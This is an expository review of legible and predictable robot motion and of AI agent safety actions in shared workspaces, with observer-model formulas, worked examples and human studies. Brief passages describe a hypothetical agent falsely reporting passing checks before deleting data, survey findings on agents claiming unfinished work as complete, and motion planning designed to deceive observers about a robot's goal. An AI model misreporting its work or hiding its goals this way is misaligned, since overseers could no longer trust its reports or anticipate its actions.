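# Legibility of AI Safety Behaviour to People in a Shared Workspace

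## Background: safety actions, legibility and predictability

In research on robots and other automated systems, the legibility of an action is how quickly and confidently an observer who does not know its purpose can infer that purpose from what is visible. Researchers have developed the idea mostly for robots that move near people. Legibility is also important for actions an AI system takes to prevent harm, because these actions tend to interrupt work, and the people they interrupt must interpret them immediately.

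A worker at an assembly bench reaches past a robot arm for a box of screws, and the arm halts in mid-air because a sensor has detected the worker's sleeve inside a protected zone. The worker sees only that the arm has stopped. The reason could be a safety response, the end of a cycle, a jammed gripper, or somebody further down the line pressing a button.

An AI agent is a language-model system that carries out multi-step work with software tools. Suppose a developer asks one to move a company's customer records from an old database table to a new one. Halfway through, the agent stops because its next command would delete a batch of old records that don't match their new copies. A colleague who did not set the task and cannot see the developer's session is waiting to release a feature that needs the new table. The colleague can see only that the table holds half the customers and has shown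 no activity for twenty minutes.

When an agent goes quiet, a colleague has several plausible explanations. The agent may have found a danger, or it may have run out of quota. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 39% reported hitting usage limits before a task was complete, and 25% reported losing progress when an agent's working context unexpectedly reset. People act on their guess about why the agent stopped. Someone who thinks the arm has jammed may lean in to free it, and someone who thinks the agent has crashed may run the remaining steps by hand and delete the records it stopped to protect.

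A safety action is anything an AI system does, or declines to do, to avoid harm. Examples include slowing down, stopping, asking, refusing, undoing an action and handing over to a person. The user is the person who gave the system its task and can instruct it. A co-worker is anyone who shares the workspace and is affected by the system's actions. Users are often co-workers too, but many co-workers, such as the colleague waiting on the database, are not users.

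This definition classifies actions by their purpose, so a safety action can still turn out badly. A half-moved database table, for example, may be worse than either the old table or the new one. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses the example of a surgeon, who should decline a doubtful operation rather than stop partway through it. Claude, likewise, should ideally raise concerns before starting a task, because incomplete actions can do more harm than finishing or never starting. This advice only helps if the problem is visible at the start, which it may not have been in the database case.

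### What a co-worker has to work out

To respond sensibly, a co-worker needs to infer what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) cites already classic results showing that flight management systems, the most advanced automation on the flight deck, left airline pilots baffled about all three in some situations.

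A person can have one answer and lack the others. A red lamp on the arm shows the worker that it has stopped, but not why. A worker who knows why may still not know whether the arm will restart by itself once the sleeve is out of the way or wait for someone to press a button. That is the most important thing to know when a hand is near the gripper.

In the database case, it is hard to tell even what the agent is doing. A paused agent, a crashed agent and an agent still working through a long step can all look the same from outside, because in each case nothing visible happens. Many safety actions present this problem because they consist of not doing something.

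### Legibility and predictability

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that legibility and predictability are different properties and often conflict. Roboticists had previously assumed that a robot's intentions would be clear if it moved as people expected. Legibility is how well an observer can infer an action's purpose from the action, while predictability is how well the action matches what an observer who already knows its purpose would expect.

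Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, tied legibility and predictability to two inferences that psychologists had described in how people read each other. Someone who sees a person pouring coffee beans into a grinder infers that the person wants coffee, while someone who already knows that the person wants coffee expects the beans and the grinder. They also drew a comparison with handwriting. People try to write legibly for a reader but fall back on habit in a diary, and a friend who opened the diary would expect the scrawl.

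Legibility and predictability coincide when only one goal could explain the action. If a single cup stands on a table, a robot hand that moves straight towards it does what anyone who knew the goal would expect, and shows the goal to anyone who didn't. If a second cup stands close beside the first, the two properties conflict. The straight reach is still the expected one, but for much of its length it could be heading for either cup. A hand that swings out wide, away from the wrong cup, shows its target early, but few people would have predicted its path. Dragan and Srinivasa also gave formulas for both properties, which a robot can use to score and plan its own paths.

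Safety actions divide the people in a workspace in the same way. Suppose the developer had told the agent never to delete a record without a matching copy. The developer knows the purpose of the stop, so it is predictable to them, even reassuring. The waiting colleague has to infer the purpose from the stop alone, and it isn't legible enough for that. An action can also be legible but unpredictable. If the agent undoes its whole change and posts the reason in the team's channel, the team doesn't have to guess why, though probably nobody expected it.

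Extending the idea from reaching arms to halts and refusals is not straightforward. Researchers have extended it from movement to decision making, but *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) points out that most of that work involves one agent making itself clear to one human. A deeper difficulty is that the theory assumes the observer already knows the possible goals, such as reaching for one cup or another. A worker who has never heard of the protected zone would not think of "it detected my sleeve" as a possible reason for a halt.

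### Transparency and trust

Transparency means that information is available, whereas legibility depends on what a person can learn from it in the time they have. Even if an agent logs every command and every reason, the log won't help a colleague who doesn't know it exists or would need an hour to read it. People may not look at logs much either. Only 20% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed reported logging or auditing agent actions, although 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands.

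Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be transparent with its "principal hierarchy", which consists of Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and users. A colleague who is merely waiting falls outside that hierarchy, though Claude should also give weight to other people's interests and should basically never deceive anyone it deals with. When Claude declines part of a task, it should make clear to the user that it is not helping, but it may withhold its reasons if that seems prudent.

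Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when they stand to lose if it fails. People can trust a system they don't understand. A worker who has leaned past the same robot arm a thousand times without injury may trust it completely and have no idea what makes it stop. Better understanding can also lower trust, and sometimes should. A colleague who reads that an AI agent came within one command of deleting good records may reasonably want someone to watch the next job more closely.

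People's ability to read a robot and their trust in it seem to go together in some settings. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reported that predictable and legible motion improved people's performance on a physical task with a robot and raised measures such as trust and comfort. But a high trust score alone is poor evidence that people could read the robot.

### Safe actions that look wrong, unsafe ones that look right

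The arm at the assembly bench acted correctly but looked broken. There is some evidence that people tend towards this kind of interpretation when a machine behaves strangely enough. Dragan and Srinivasa showed 90 people the first half of a simulated robot's path towards one of two targets. People who saw a wildly exaggerated path believed more strongly that the robot was heading for neither target than people who saw a moderately exaggerated one. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that these observers may also decide that the robot is malfunctioning, though the study did not measure that belief. The study also used odd paths and no safety stops, so applying its findings to a halted arm is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

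The opposite error, in which an unsafe action looks careful, is harder to notice. For example, the database agent might announce a backup, run its checks, report that they all passed and delete the old table, even though the backup file is empty. The colleague would have seen only signs of care. Developers regularly encounter milder versions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% said they often encountered agents claiming completion while parts of the work were missing or broken, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

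Some of the shortcuts people use make them easier to mislead. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, describes developers treating test results as a guarantee that code is correct. A passing test run is a visible sign of care, but its value as evidence depends on how good the tests are.

A designer could produce the false impression on purpose. Dragan extended the mathematics of legible motion to deception, where the movement leads an observer to infer the wrong goal. So besides knowing that people find a system's actions clear, one has to know whether they notice when an action that looks clear and careful is dangerous.

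### Predictable, observable, directable

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, approached the same problem by studying teamwork. Klein and colleagues start from joint activity, an extended set of actions by people who coordinate with each other. Joint activity depends on an often tacit agreement to work together, which they call the Basic Compact. The parties must also be able to predict and direct one another, and maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share.

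The compact requires a party that intends to drop out to signal this to the others, a duty that closely fits safety actions. Klein and colleagues give the example of a driver rushing someone to hospital, who turns on the emergency blinkers to tell other drivers that the car will no longer behave as they expect. An arm that halts, or an agent that stops midway, has in effect dropped out of the shared task for a good reason, and the people nearby need a similar signal.

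Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that designers must build in two features from the beginning. Observability lets people see what the automation is doing and will do next, and directability lets them redirect it when they see a need to. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, added predictability and made all three requirements for designing robots that work with people. They argued that others should be able to see the relevant parts of a robot's status, rely on its actions when planning their own, and influence its behaviour with anything from a warning to a command.

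Johnson and colleagues knew of the distinction between legibility and predictability but, for simplicity, used "predictability" for both. This hides the difference between the developer, who knows what the agent is for, and the colleague, who has to guess, though it may do little harm in a designer's checklist. Directability often differs between the two people as well, since the developer can tell the agent to carry on and the colleague may have no way to.

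Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. Klein and colleagues found that the usual remedy, an alarm at a fixed threshold, tends to go off either too early and too often or too late. They also warned in 2004 that making an agent more adaptable may make it less predictable to the people around it. That concern is much stronger for an AI agent that works out a new route through each task.

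### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the controlled evidence on these questions comes from studies of robots and cockpits. With a robot, researchers can show different groups the same scene, change only the path of the arm, and time how long people take to name the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa did this online with several hundred people watching videos. The evidence on software agents is newer and consists mostly of surveys, interviews and observation of use. Wu and colleagues gathered their answers in August and September 2026 from a sample they did not intend to be representative, and the answers record what developers believe they do, which may differ from what they actually do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes existing research on overseeing agents as largely conceptual. Both studies recruited developers who use agents themselves, and neither was designed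 to study coworkers who did not give the agent its task but are waiting for its output.

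## How people infer a robot's goal from its motion, and how planners use this

To move legibly, a robot needs an observer model, which is a way to estimate what a person will conclude from each movement. Dragan and Srinivasa's version, which many later planners use, is based on the assumption that people expect others to act efficiently.

People infer someone's goal by assuming that the person's actions make sense for reaching it. Psychologists call this the principle of rational action. If someone reaches straight past the salt towards the pepper, we conclude that they want the pepper, because that would be an odd way to get the salt. Dragan and Srinivasa cite studies in which infants show surprise at actions that make no sense for the apparent goal, and evidence that this expectation extends to robots.

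### The observer model, step by step

The robot first assigns each path a cost, C, which is lower for paths that look more efficient to the observer. The simplest choice is the length of the path. Dragan and Srinivasa mostly used the squared speed of the hand, added up over the whole movement, which also favours direct, smooth reaches. C describes what the observer expects, which may differ from what suits the robot's motors.

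An observer who knows the robot's goal expects it to take the lowest-cost path. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore score a path's predictability as exp(−C), where C is the path's cost, so each extra unit of cost divides the score by about 2.7.

Legibility needs the reverse inference. The observer has seen the hand travel from its start, S, to some point Q, and wants to know which goal G it is heading for. By Bayes' rule, the answer depends on how likely this movement would be if G were the goal, and on how likely G seemed before the robot moved (the prior). To get the likelihood, Dragan and Srinivasa take all the paths from S to G that begin with the observed stretch, and compare them with all the paths from S to G. Each path counts in proportion to exp(−C), so that a wasteful path is improbable but never impossible. Adding up every possible path is impractical, so they approximate each sum by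 its cheapest member. The result is:

$$P(G \mid S \to Q) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\left(-C[S \to Q] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\; P(G)$$

Here V_G(Q) is the cost of the lowest-cost path from the hand's current position to G, V_G(S) is the same quantity measured from the start, and P(G) is the prior. The numerator reflects the cost of reaching G via the observed movement, and the denominator reflects the cost of going there directly. A goal is therefore likely if the movement so far is hardly a detour on the way there. The robot computes this for every candidate goal and scales the results to add up to 1.

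The cost of the movement so far, C[S → Q], is the same for every goal the observer considers, so it cancels in the scaling. The modelled observer's inference therefore depends only on the hand's current position and not on how it got there, although a real person might well remember seeing the hand swerve.

### A worked example

In this example, cost is path length. The hand starts at (0,0), goal A is at (−1,4), goal B is at (1,4), and the observer initially thinks both goals are equally likely. Both are 4.12 units from the start, so the denominator also cancels, and only the remaining distance to each goal matters.

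Suppose the robot reaches straight for B. Halfway there, at (0.5,2), the hand is 2.06 units from B and 2.50 from A:

$$P(B) = \frac{e^{-2.06}}{e^{-2.06} + e^{-2.50}} \approx 0.61$$

Half the reach is over, and the observer is not much better off than someone tossing a coin.

If the path instead bends to the right through (1.2,2), the hand at that point is 2.01 units from B and 2.97 from A, and the observer gives B a probability of 0.72. The whole path is about 5% longer, at 4.34 units instead of 4.12. The hand is barely closer to B than it was on the straight path, so nearly all the gain in probability comes from being further from A.

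These figures are sensitive to the prior. If the observer has watched the robot choose A nine times out of ten, they assign B a probability of only 0.23 at the bend. Likewise, a worker whose robot arm jams every day will expect a halt to be another jam, and a safety stop will have to look more than slightly different before the worker suspects it is one.

They also depend on the unit of length. Even with the hand resting on B, the formula gives B a probability of only 0.88, because A is just two units away. If we measured the same table in units a tenth of the size, the observer would give B a probability of 0.99 halfway along the straight path, and bending the path would be pointless. So a designer has to fit the scale of the cost to how well real people tell goals apart, which can't be worked out from geometry alone.

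### Scoring a path and limiting the exaggeration

The example looked at one instant. The legibility score covers the whole path, as a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives the true goal, G*:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid S \to \xi(t))\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

ξ is the path and ξ(t) is the hand's position at time t. The weight f(t) favours the early part of the movement, because any path gives the goal away in the end. A common choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the total duration. With that weight, and with the hand advancing at the same rate in both cases, the straight path in the example scores about 0.58 and the bent one about 0.63.

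To plan a legible path, the robot starts with the most efficient one and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises its legibility score. The resulting path bows away from the wrong goal, much as an animator might draw it, although Dragan and Srinivasa did not program in any exaggeration. The path bows more when the goals are closer together. With three goals in a row, bending the path to the middle one does not make it more legible, because a bend to either side suggests a neighbouring goal.

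Legible motion can also conflict with caution. Even when Dragan and Srinivasa penalised closeness to obstacles, the optimisation pushed the path much nearer to one than an observer would expect, because this made it easier to tell which of two goals the robot was heading for. If the obstacle were a person's elbow, the most legible path would bring the robot too close to it.

Dragan and Srinivasa showed that in a scene with two goals, the score can keep rising however far the path curves outward. In the worked example, a path through (3,2) would raise the observer's confidence in the robot's goal to 0.84 by the halfway point, but it would be 56% longer, and most people would by then be unsure what the robot was doing. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) therefore capped the cost at C ≤ β, where β sets how far the path may stray from the efficient one. They call the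 permitted range a trust region, because it is where they trust the observer model.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested seven settings of the cap, β, with 297 usable responses from people watching a simulated dot. Legibility rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off. They had expected it to fall at the loosest setting, 320, but it did not fall significantly. However, people at that setting tended to answer either at once or only at the very end, which suggested that the middle of the path was confusing. In the follow-up, 90 people therefore saw only the first half of a path. Confidence, with confident wrong answers counted against it, was higher at 40 than at 320 or with no exaggeration. The value 40 is specific to that scene and cost function. Dragan and Srinivasa list finding β for other situations among the open problems, along with finding C.

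### Tests with people

In an experiment reported in 2013, Dragan and colleagues tested whether legibility and predictability differ for human observers. They recruited 432 people online, who watched a dot, a two-armed robot or a human arm reach for one of two neighbouring objects. People identified the target sooner and more reliably on the legible paths, scoring 6.75 on average against 5.73 on the predictable ones. Random guessing would have scored about 2.5. The effect was statistically significant but small.

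People's expectations were less consistent. They rated the straight path as closer to what they had imagined for the dot and the human arm, but not for the robot. The researchers then asked five more people how they thought the robot would reach, and each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. In effect, each person had a different C. This is probably the method's most serious practical weakness, since the planner needs a C before it can plan any motion.

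Watching a video of a robot also differs greatly from working beside one. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot in a mock coffee shop. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups while the person collected the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins, so the person had to work out which cup the robot was fetching before they could usefully start.

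Each participant did the task three times, with a different kind of robot motion each time. Predictable motion went efficiently to the cup, and legible motion exaggerated the reach to show which cup the robot was going for. Functional motion came from a standard planner that searches semi-randomly for any route that avoids collisions. The researchers generated several functional paths and used the least legible, so this condition is closer to a worst case than a typical one. They varied the order of the conditions and told participants only that they were testing three "programs".

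All the movements took the same time, so the hand had to move faster along the legible paths, which are longer. A robot with a speed limit near people could not always do this.

The main test was the third order in each round, when the two remaining candidate cups stood far from the robot and close together. The researchers measured coordination time, from the robot's first movement until the person named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. Coordination time was 33% lower with legible motion than with predictable motion, and functional motion was by far the slowest. Of the 18 participants, 17 were quicker with legible than with predictable motion. On the first order, where the cups stood well apart, coordination time did not differ between legible and predictable motion, as the observer model implies.

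People recognised the cup sooner when the motion was legible, but total task time did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion. Video recordings may explain why, as they show some people who had guessed the cup early hesitating and looking back at the arm to check. A clearer signal can therefore save less time on the task than it saves in recognising the goal, because people use some of the time gained to check their guess.

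Twelve of the 18 participants preferred legible motion. Participants felt equally safe with legible and predictable motion, which makes sense because knowing where an arm is going doesn't guarantee that it won't hit you. They rated functional motion lower on every scale, including safety and comfort, yet most were quite happy to work beside the arm as it twisted. Their main complaint was that they couldn't coordinate with it. The researchers suspected that being in a laboratory made people trust the robot too much.

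Several participants read intentions into the functional motion. One thought the robot was searching before it chose a cup, and another said it "tricked me". The planner had done neither. When people can't tell what a robot's purpose is, they seem to assume one, which may be wrong.

The study is small, with 18 people and one ambiguous order per condition. Its result on coordination time is still hard to dismiss because it was so consistent across participants. The comparisons of task time and ratings are weaker, and a larger study might have found differences that this one missed.

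### How people rationalised legible motion

The researchers had predicted that participants would find legible motion clearer and predictable motion closer to their expectations. Instead, the two ratings were strongly correlated (0.91), and people tended to rate legible motion as more predictable. Some described the exaggerated reach as direct or efficient. Some called the straight reach inefficient or mistakenly said that it had started towards the wrong cup.

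Legible motion made the job easier, and people concluded that they would have expected that motion all along. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues call this rationalisation.

To check this, the researchers ran an online study with 16 people who did not have to make tea. Participants saw a movement from the practice round, imagined how the robot would move in the ambiguous scene, and then watched the predictable and legible versions. They chose the predictable version as the better match about 70% of the time, significantly more than chance. The researchers concluded that people rationalise only when the task requires them to infer the robot's intent.

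The follow-up supports that explanation but doesn't settle it, because it changed two things. It removed the task, and it asked people to form their expectation before they saw the motion, whereas the tea participants gave their ratings afterwards. Either change could explain why the predictable version did better. Whichever was responsible, asking "Did the robot do what you expected?" after the event is risky, because a co-worker who coped easily with a sudden stop may sincerely report having seen it coming.

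### From paths to plans

An AI agent in a software workspace works in separate steps, such as creating a table, copying records and deleting a file. It has no arm to move in a wide arc, so a planner that applies the same ideas there has to score steps instead of curves.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores one movement at a time. It studies robot arms for people with motor impairments, who steer with a joystick while the robot guesses the target and helps. At each moment, the robot compares how probable a movement would look if the guessed object were the target with how probable it would look if the target were the most confusable alternative. It then picks a movement that balances the ratio of these probabilities against progress towards the object.

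In a simulation with 20 people and two targets close together, Liu and colleagues paused each trial halfway and asked whether the robot had understood the person's goal. People thought it had in 38% of trials with ordinary assistance and in 96% or 99% with legible assistance, depending on how much weight legibility had. When asked which target the robot had inferred, people were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, barely better than chance. In a test on a real arm, 15 people put 27% less effort into the joystick with legible assistance, but the task took 12% longer.

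Some people in the simulation found the strongest legibility setting too assertive and rated it lower for collaboration. Liu and colleagues did not test a robot that is confident in a mistaken belief, but they point out that clear, assertive help could make the mistake more conspicuous and harder for the user to ignore.

*Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu et al., 2018) considers full sequences of actions and how well an observer can predict the remaining actions from the first ones. The observer already knows the goal, such as visiting five targets, but not the order. The planner looks for a beginning that makes the rest of the sequence easy to predict. In one example, the shortest route starts at target 5, which makes target 4 an obvious next stop but leaves the order of the other three unclear. Starting at target 1 makes the route slightly longer, but nearly anyone can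 then predict that the robot will continue to 2, 3, 4 and 5.

The observer model closely resembles Dragan and Srinivasa's. It weights each possible continuation by exp(−βc), where c is the continuation's cost and β is a "rationality coefficient", unrelated to the cap of the same name, that sets how strictly the observer expects efficiency. This β is the adjustable scale that the worked example lacked. In an online experiment that recruited 242 people, the model's predictions of how often people would guess the remaining sequence correlated at 0.87 with how often they did. In a second study, with physical robots, people did the task better with this planner than with the efficient one, and preferred it.

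This may be the more useful property for a user, who already knows the task. The developer in the database example knows that the agent is moving customer records, but needs to know whether it will carry on, wait or undo its work. The terminology is unsettled. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses "plan legibility" for a similar problem, in which the observer knows the goal and has to guess the plan. More often, the term refers to plans that reveal an unknown goal, which is what the waiting colleague needs.

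Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, use it in that more common sense. They replace the cost of a path with the length of a plan. For each candidate goal, the planner finds the shortest plan that reaches it and the shortest that also includes the actions observed so far. R is the first length divided by the second. If R is 1, the observed actions fit an efficient plan for that goal. Lower values mean the actions would have wasted effort if that were the goal. The observer's probability for each goal is proportional to exp(R/τ) times the prior, where τ sets how sharply the observer discriminates between goals.

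As an invented example, suppose a colleague thinks the database agent is either moving the records or purging old ones. A purge takes three steps: count the records, back them up and delete. A move takes four: create a new table, count, back up and copy. If the agent starts by counting, R is 1 for both goals and the colleague can't tell which it is pursuing. If it starts by creating the table, R is still 1 for the move but falls to 3/4 for the purge, which would now take four steps. With τ at 0.25 and equal priors, the colleague assigns the move a probability of 0.73. Creating the table first only changes the order of the move's four steps, so it makes the goal clearer without adding work. A robot arm can seldom make its goal clearer with so little extra effort.

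Persiani and Hellström also separate the planner's model of the task from the observer's model. In their example, a rescue robot crosses a building full of obstacles while a commander outside follows its position on a map that shows none. The robot scores its routes using the commander's map, and the most legible route takes it over obstacles that the efficient route avoids. That choice would baffle someone who saw only the robot's own map. A software agent that planned to be legible to its colleagues would likewise need to estimate what they can see and what they think it might be doing.

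Their method produces up to 200 different plans for the true goal, scores each one step by step in the observer's model, subtracts a penalty for length and keeps the best. They ran it on nine standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering parcels, with four candidate goals each. The extra plan length that came with greater legibility varied widely. With no length penalty and an observer who saw everything, one domain gained 32% in legibility with plans 10% longer. In the block-stacking domain, legibility rose about two and a half times, but the plans were six times as long, because the planner could repeat loops of actions that pointed to the goal without getting any closer to it. An agent that did this in a shared repository would leave its colleagues with many useless commits. A strong length penalty removed the loops, but also nearly all of the gain in legibility.

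Persiani and Hellström ran these tests without human participants. When they simulated observers who missed up to 80% of the details, the benefit of legible planning fell in some domains and rose in others. They leave testing whether their measure matches human judgement to future work.

*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) builds the observer's limited view into the planning. The agent knows the full state of the task and what the observer has seen, so it can track the observer's probable beliefs and choose actions to correct them, for instance by taking a route that passes in front of the observer. An agent whose colleagues see the database and the team channel but not its session is in a fairly similar position.

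Their framework, following earlier work, also covers explicability, meaning that behaviour appears to have some purpose. To measure it, they add a dummy goal, representing random behaviour, to the observer's list of possible goals, and the agent tries to keep its probability low. Dragan and Srinivasa's original model has no dummy goal, so it cannot represent an observer who decides that the robot is broken. That may be the most important belief to prevent when an agent has just halted for safety.

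A shared workspace usually has several observers who know different things. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) plans for more than one observer at a time but still uses the original observer model. Observers also do not always stand still and watch, so *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) studied people walking down a hallway.

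### Learned motion generators

Optimising each path separately requires a cost function and a lot of computation. A newer approach is to train a generator on example paths. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) used diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise step by step into something resembling their training data, here robot paths. They created varied curved paths and ranked them by a simplified legibility score. One model learned to draw a path at any requested level, from −1 (highly ambiguous) through 0 (efficient) to 1 (highly legible), and a second learned to turn the path into robot movements. In simulated reaching, the system always reached its target, and at its highest setting it was about as legible as an earlier generator that could produce only maximally legible motion.

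The bottom half of that dial deliberately makes a robot's goal hard to infer. Shi and colleagues suggest that this could help in adversarial settings. It also means that a system that makes its goal clear and one that hides it can differ by a single number that nobody in the room can see.

Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, automated the choice between legible and efficient motion. Their system draws an imaginary ellipse between the robot and its goal. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, the robot moves legibly. Otherwise it takes the efficient path. They tested the system in simulation on an arm and a wheeled robot. Their approach fits the tea study, where legible motion helped only when the cups were close together.

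Neither team tested its generator on people, and their measures of legibility are a weak substitute. Both teams used a measure that scores a path higher for keeping its distance from the wrong goal. That score can keep rising long after observers have begun to doubt that the robot is heading for either goal. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues counter this by also scoring efficiency, but their formula sets the balance between the two, and no observers have yet confirmed that it is right.

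## When legible motion fails to inform

A planner for legible motion relies on a simplified model of the observer. The basic version assumes a single person who wants to know the robot's goal and watches the whole movement attentively, and it ignores the angle they watch from. People in real workspaces rarely fit this description, so a robot may take a longer path to convey information that nobody needs or receives.

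Researchers usually build observer models by hand from their own intuitions, as Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) pointed out in *SLOT-V*. They proposed learning the model from people's guesses about where a robot is heading. But their tests used guesses generated by existing hand-built models, so the results showed that the method could reproduce those models, not that it could correct them.

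### Signalling the wrong thing

Two people who meet in a corridor need to know which side to pass on, but not where the other is going. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis tested whether this is also true when one of them is a robot. They built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long in their laboratory and asked 45 people from a university to play factory inspectors, walking back and forth to put stickers on a pad at each end. A wheeled robot always travelled in the opposite direction, so it met the participant head-on at every crossing.

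Each participant met five versions of the robot, in varying order:

- The destination version made it as clear as possible which end of the hallway it was heading for. The efficient path to one end of a corridor already rules out the other, so its most legible motion was also its most predictable.
- The fixed-side version steered clearly to the left or right, on a side that the researchers assigned at random.
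- The adaptive version estimated which side the person would take and signalled the other.
- The "Social Momentum" version reinforced whichever way of passing was already emerging from the two walkers' movements.
- The last version avoided collisions and signalled nothing.

To measure how early the walkers resolved each conflict, the researchers calculated at each moment how close the two would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They treated the conflict as resolved once that distance stayed above 0.8 metres until the two had passed. The second column below gives the time between that point and the closest approach, so higher is better.

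| What the robot signalled | Conflict resolved before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence rating (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing side (Social Momentum) | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| Passing side, fixed | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Passing side, adaptive | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

The robot that signalled its destination and the robot that signalled nothing did not differ significantly. With both, a comfortable gap opened only just before the walkers met. All three robots that signalled a passing side did far better, and people also changed speed less abruptly around them. The destination robot's message was accurate but didn't help people get past, and one participant complained that it "ignored my location".

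These timings are weaker evidence about legibility than they appear. Goyal and colleagues added the measure afterwards as an exploratory analysis. It also doesn't distinguish people who understood the robot from people who benefited because it had already moved aside, and the robots that resolved conflicts earliest also did more of the avoiding. The best evidence that the signal itself helped comes from the fixed-side robot, which wasn't adjusted for the side people preferred and broke the prevailing custom about half the time, but still did better than the destination robot and the silent one.

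The researchers also asked participants whether they could tell quickly and accurately where the robot was going, and the answers did not differ significantly between the five versions. The question may be at fault, since everyone in a hallway can see where an oncoming robot is going. But without a difference on this direct measure, the case for legibility depends on how people moved.

People rated both robots that responded to them as more competent than the fixed-side robot, which scored the same as the silent one. So a clear signal can improve coordination without making the robot seem more competent, if people feel that it ignores them.

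The hallway results suggest that a safety action should convey what the other person needs to know to coordinate with the system, which may not be the system's purpose. The worker with a hand near the gripper needs to know whether the arm will restart, more than why it stopped. The colleague waiting on the half-moved database table needs to know whether they can safely touch it and whether the agent will resume by itself. For software this is still a hypothesis, because sharing a database is very different from passing a robot in a corridor.

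### Distracted observers

Goyal and colleagues represent inattention with a single number, λ, in the observer model:

$$P(g \mid \text{motion}) = \frac{\exp(-C(g)/\lambda)}{\sum_{g'} \exp(-C(g')/\lambda)}$$

Here g is a possible intention, such as passing on the left, and C(g) is the cost of carrying it out given the motion so far. Increasing λ reduces the effect of cost differences, so the observer's belief spreads out until every intention seems equally likely. As λ approaches zero, the observer becomes certain of the intention with the lowest cost. The parameter λ is the inverse of the "rationality coefficient" in the planner that Fisac, Liu and colleagues built for sequences of actions.

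In the earlier example of a hand reaching for one of two goals, the observer gave B a probability of 0.72 at the bend in the path. That calculation implicitly set λ to 1. At the same position, a very attentive observer (λ = 0.25) would give B a probability of 0.98, and a distracted one (λ = 4) would give it 0.56.

Exaggerating the motion can't fully compensate for the observer's distraction. The goals are two units apart, so the hand can never be more than two units closer to B than to A. When λ is 4, this limits the observer's confidence in B to 0.62, however far the path swings out. Under this model, a robot beside a sufficiently distracted person needs some other signal, or should assume that the person doesn't know what it is about to do.

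The model treats distraction as uncertainty, so a distracted observer still ranks the goals in the right order but is less sure. Someone who looks up from a phone after the arm has halted may be quite certain of something false, such as that the arm has finished its cycle, and the model cannot represent this mistake at any value of λ.

For their second study, Goyal and colleagues recruited another 45 people and distracted them by having them listen to a recorded passage through earbuds and answer questions about it on a phone while walking the same hallway. They met only three robots this time: the adaptive version, Social Momentum and the silent version. The task was distracting enough that people reported about twice the mental demand of the first group and walked more slowly.

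People no longer rated the robots differently, but they still moved differently around them. Conflicts ended 2.35 seconds before closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 with the adaptive robot and 0.81 with the silent one. People also changed speed less abruptly beside Social Momentum than beside the silent robot, while the adaptive robot's advantage on that measure was not statistically significant.

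The researchers predicted that legible motion would help more when people were distracted, but they found no evidence of this. The benefit was about the same as in the first study, whose participants served as the undistracted comparison group. The researchers suggest that distracted walkers respond to movement at the edge of their vision without consciously interpreting it, but they did not test this explanation. They also did not estimate anyone's λ, so the study doesn't show that the formula describes distracted people correctly. The robot also moved at only 0.33 metres per second, which may have made it safe to ignore.

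If the finding holds up, questionnaires can miss the effect of legible motion. A designer who had relied on the second group's ratings would have concluded that legible motion made no difference.

### Observers at another angle

When a robot arm swings to the right to show that it is reaching for the right-hand bottle, the motion is easy to read from across the table. Someone sitting beside the robot can barely see the swing, because most of it runs along their line of sight. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) addressed this by projecting the path and the goals onto the flat image that the observer sees and calculating legibility there. From the side, the farther bottle appears higher up, so the arm exaggerates its motion upwards instead of sideways. The new path is no less efficient for the robot than the old one, but it is less legible to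 an observer with a complete view of the scene.

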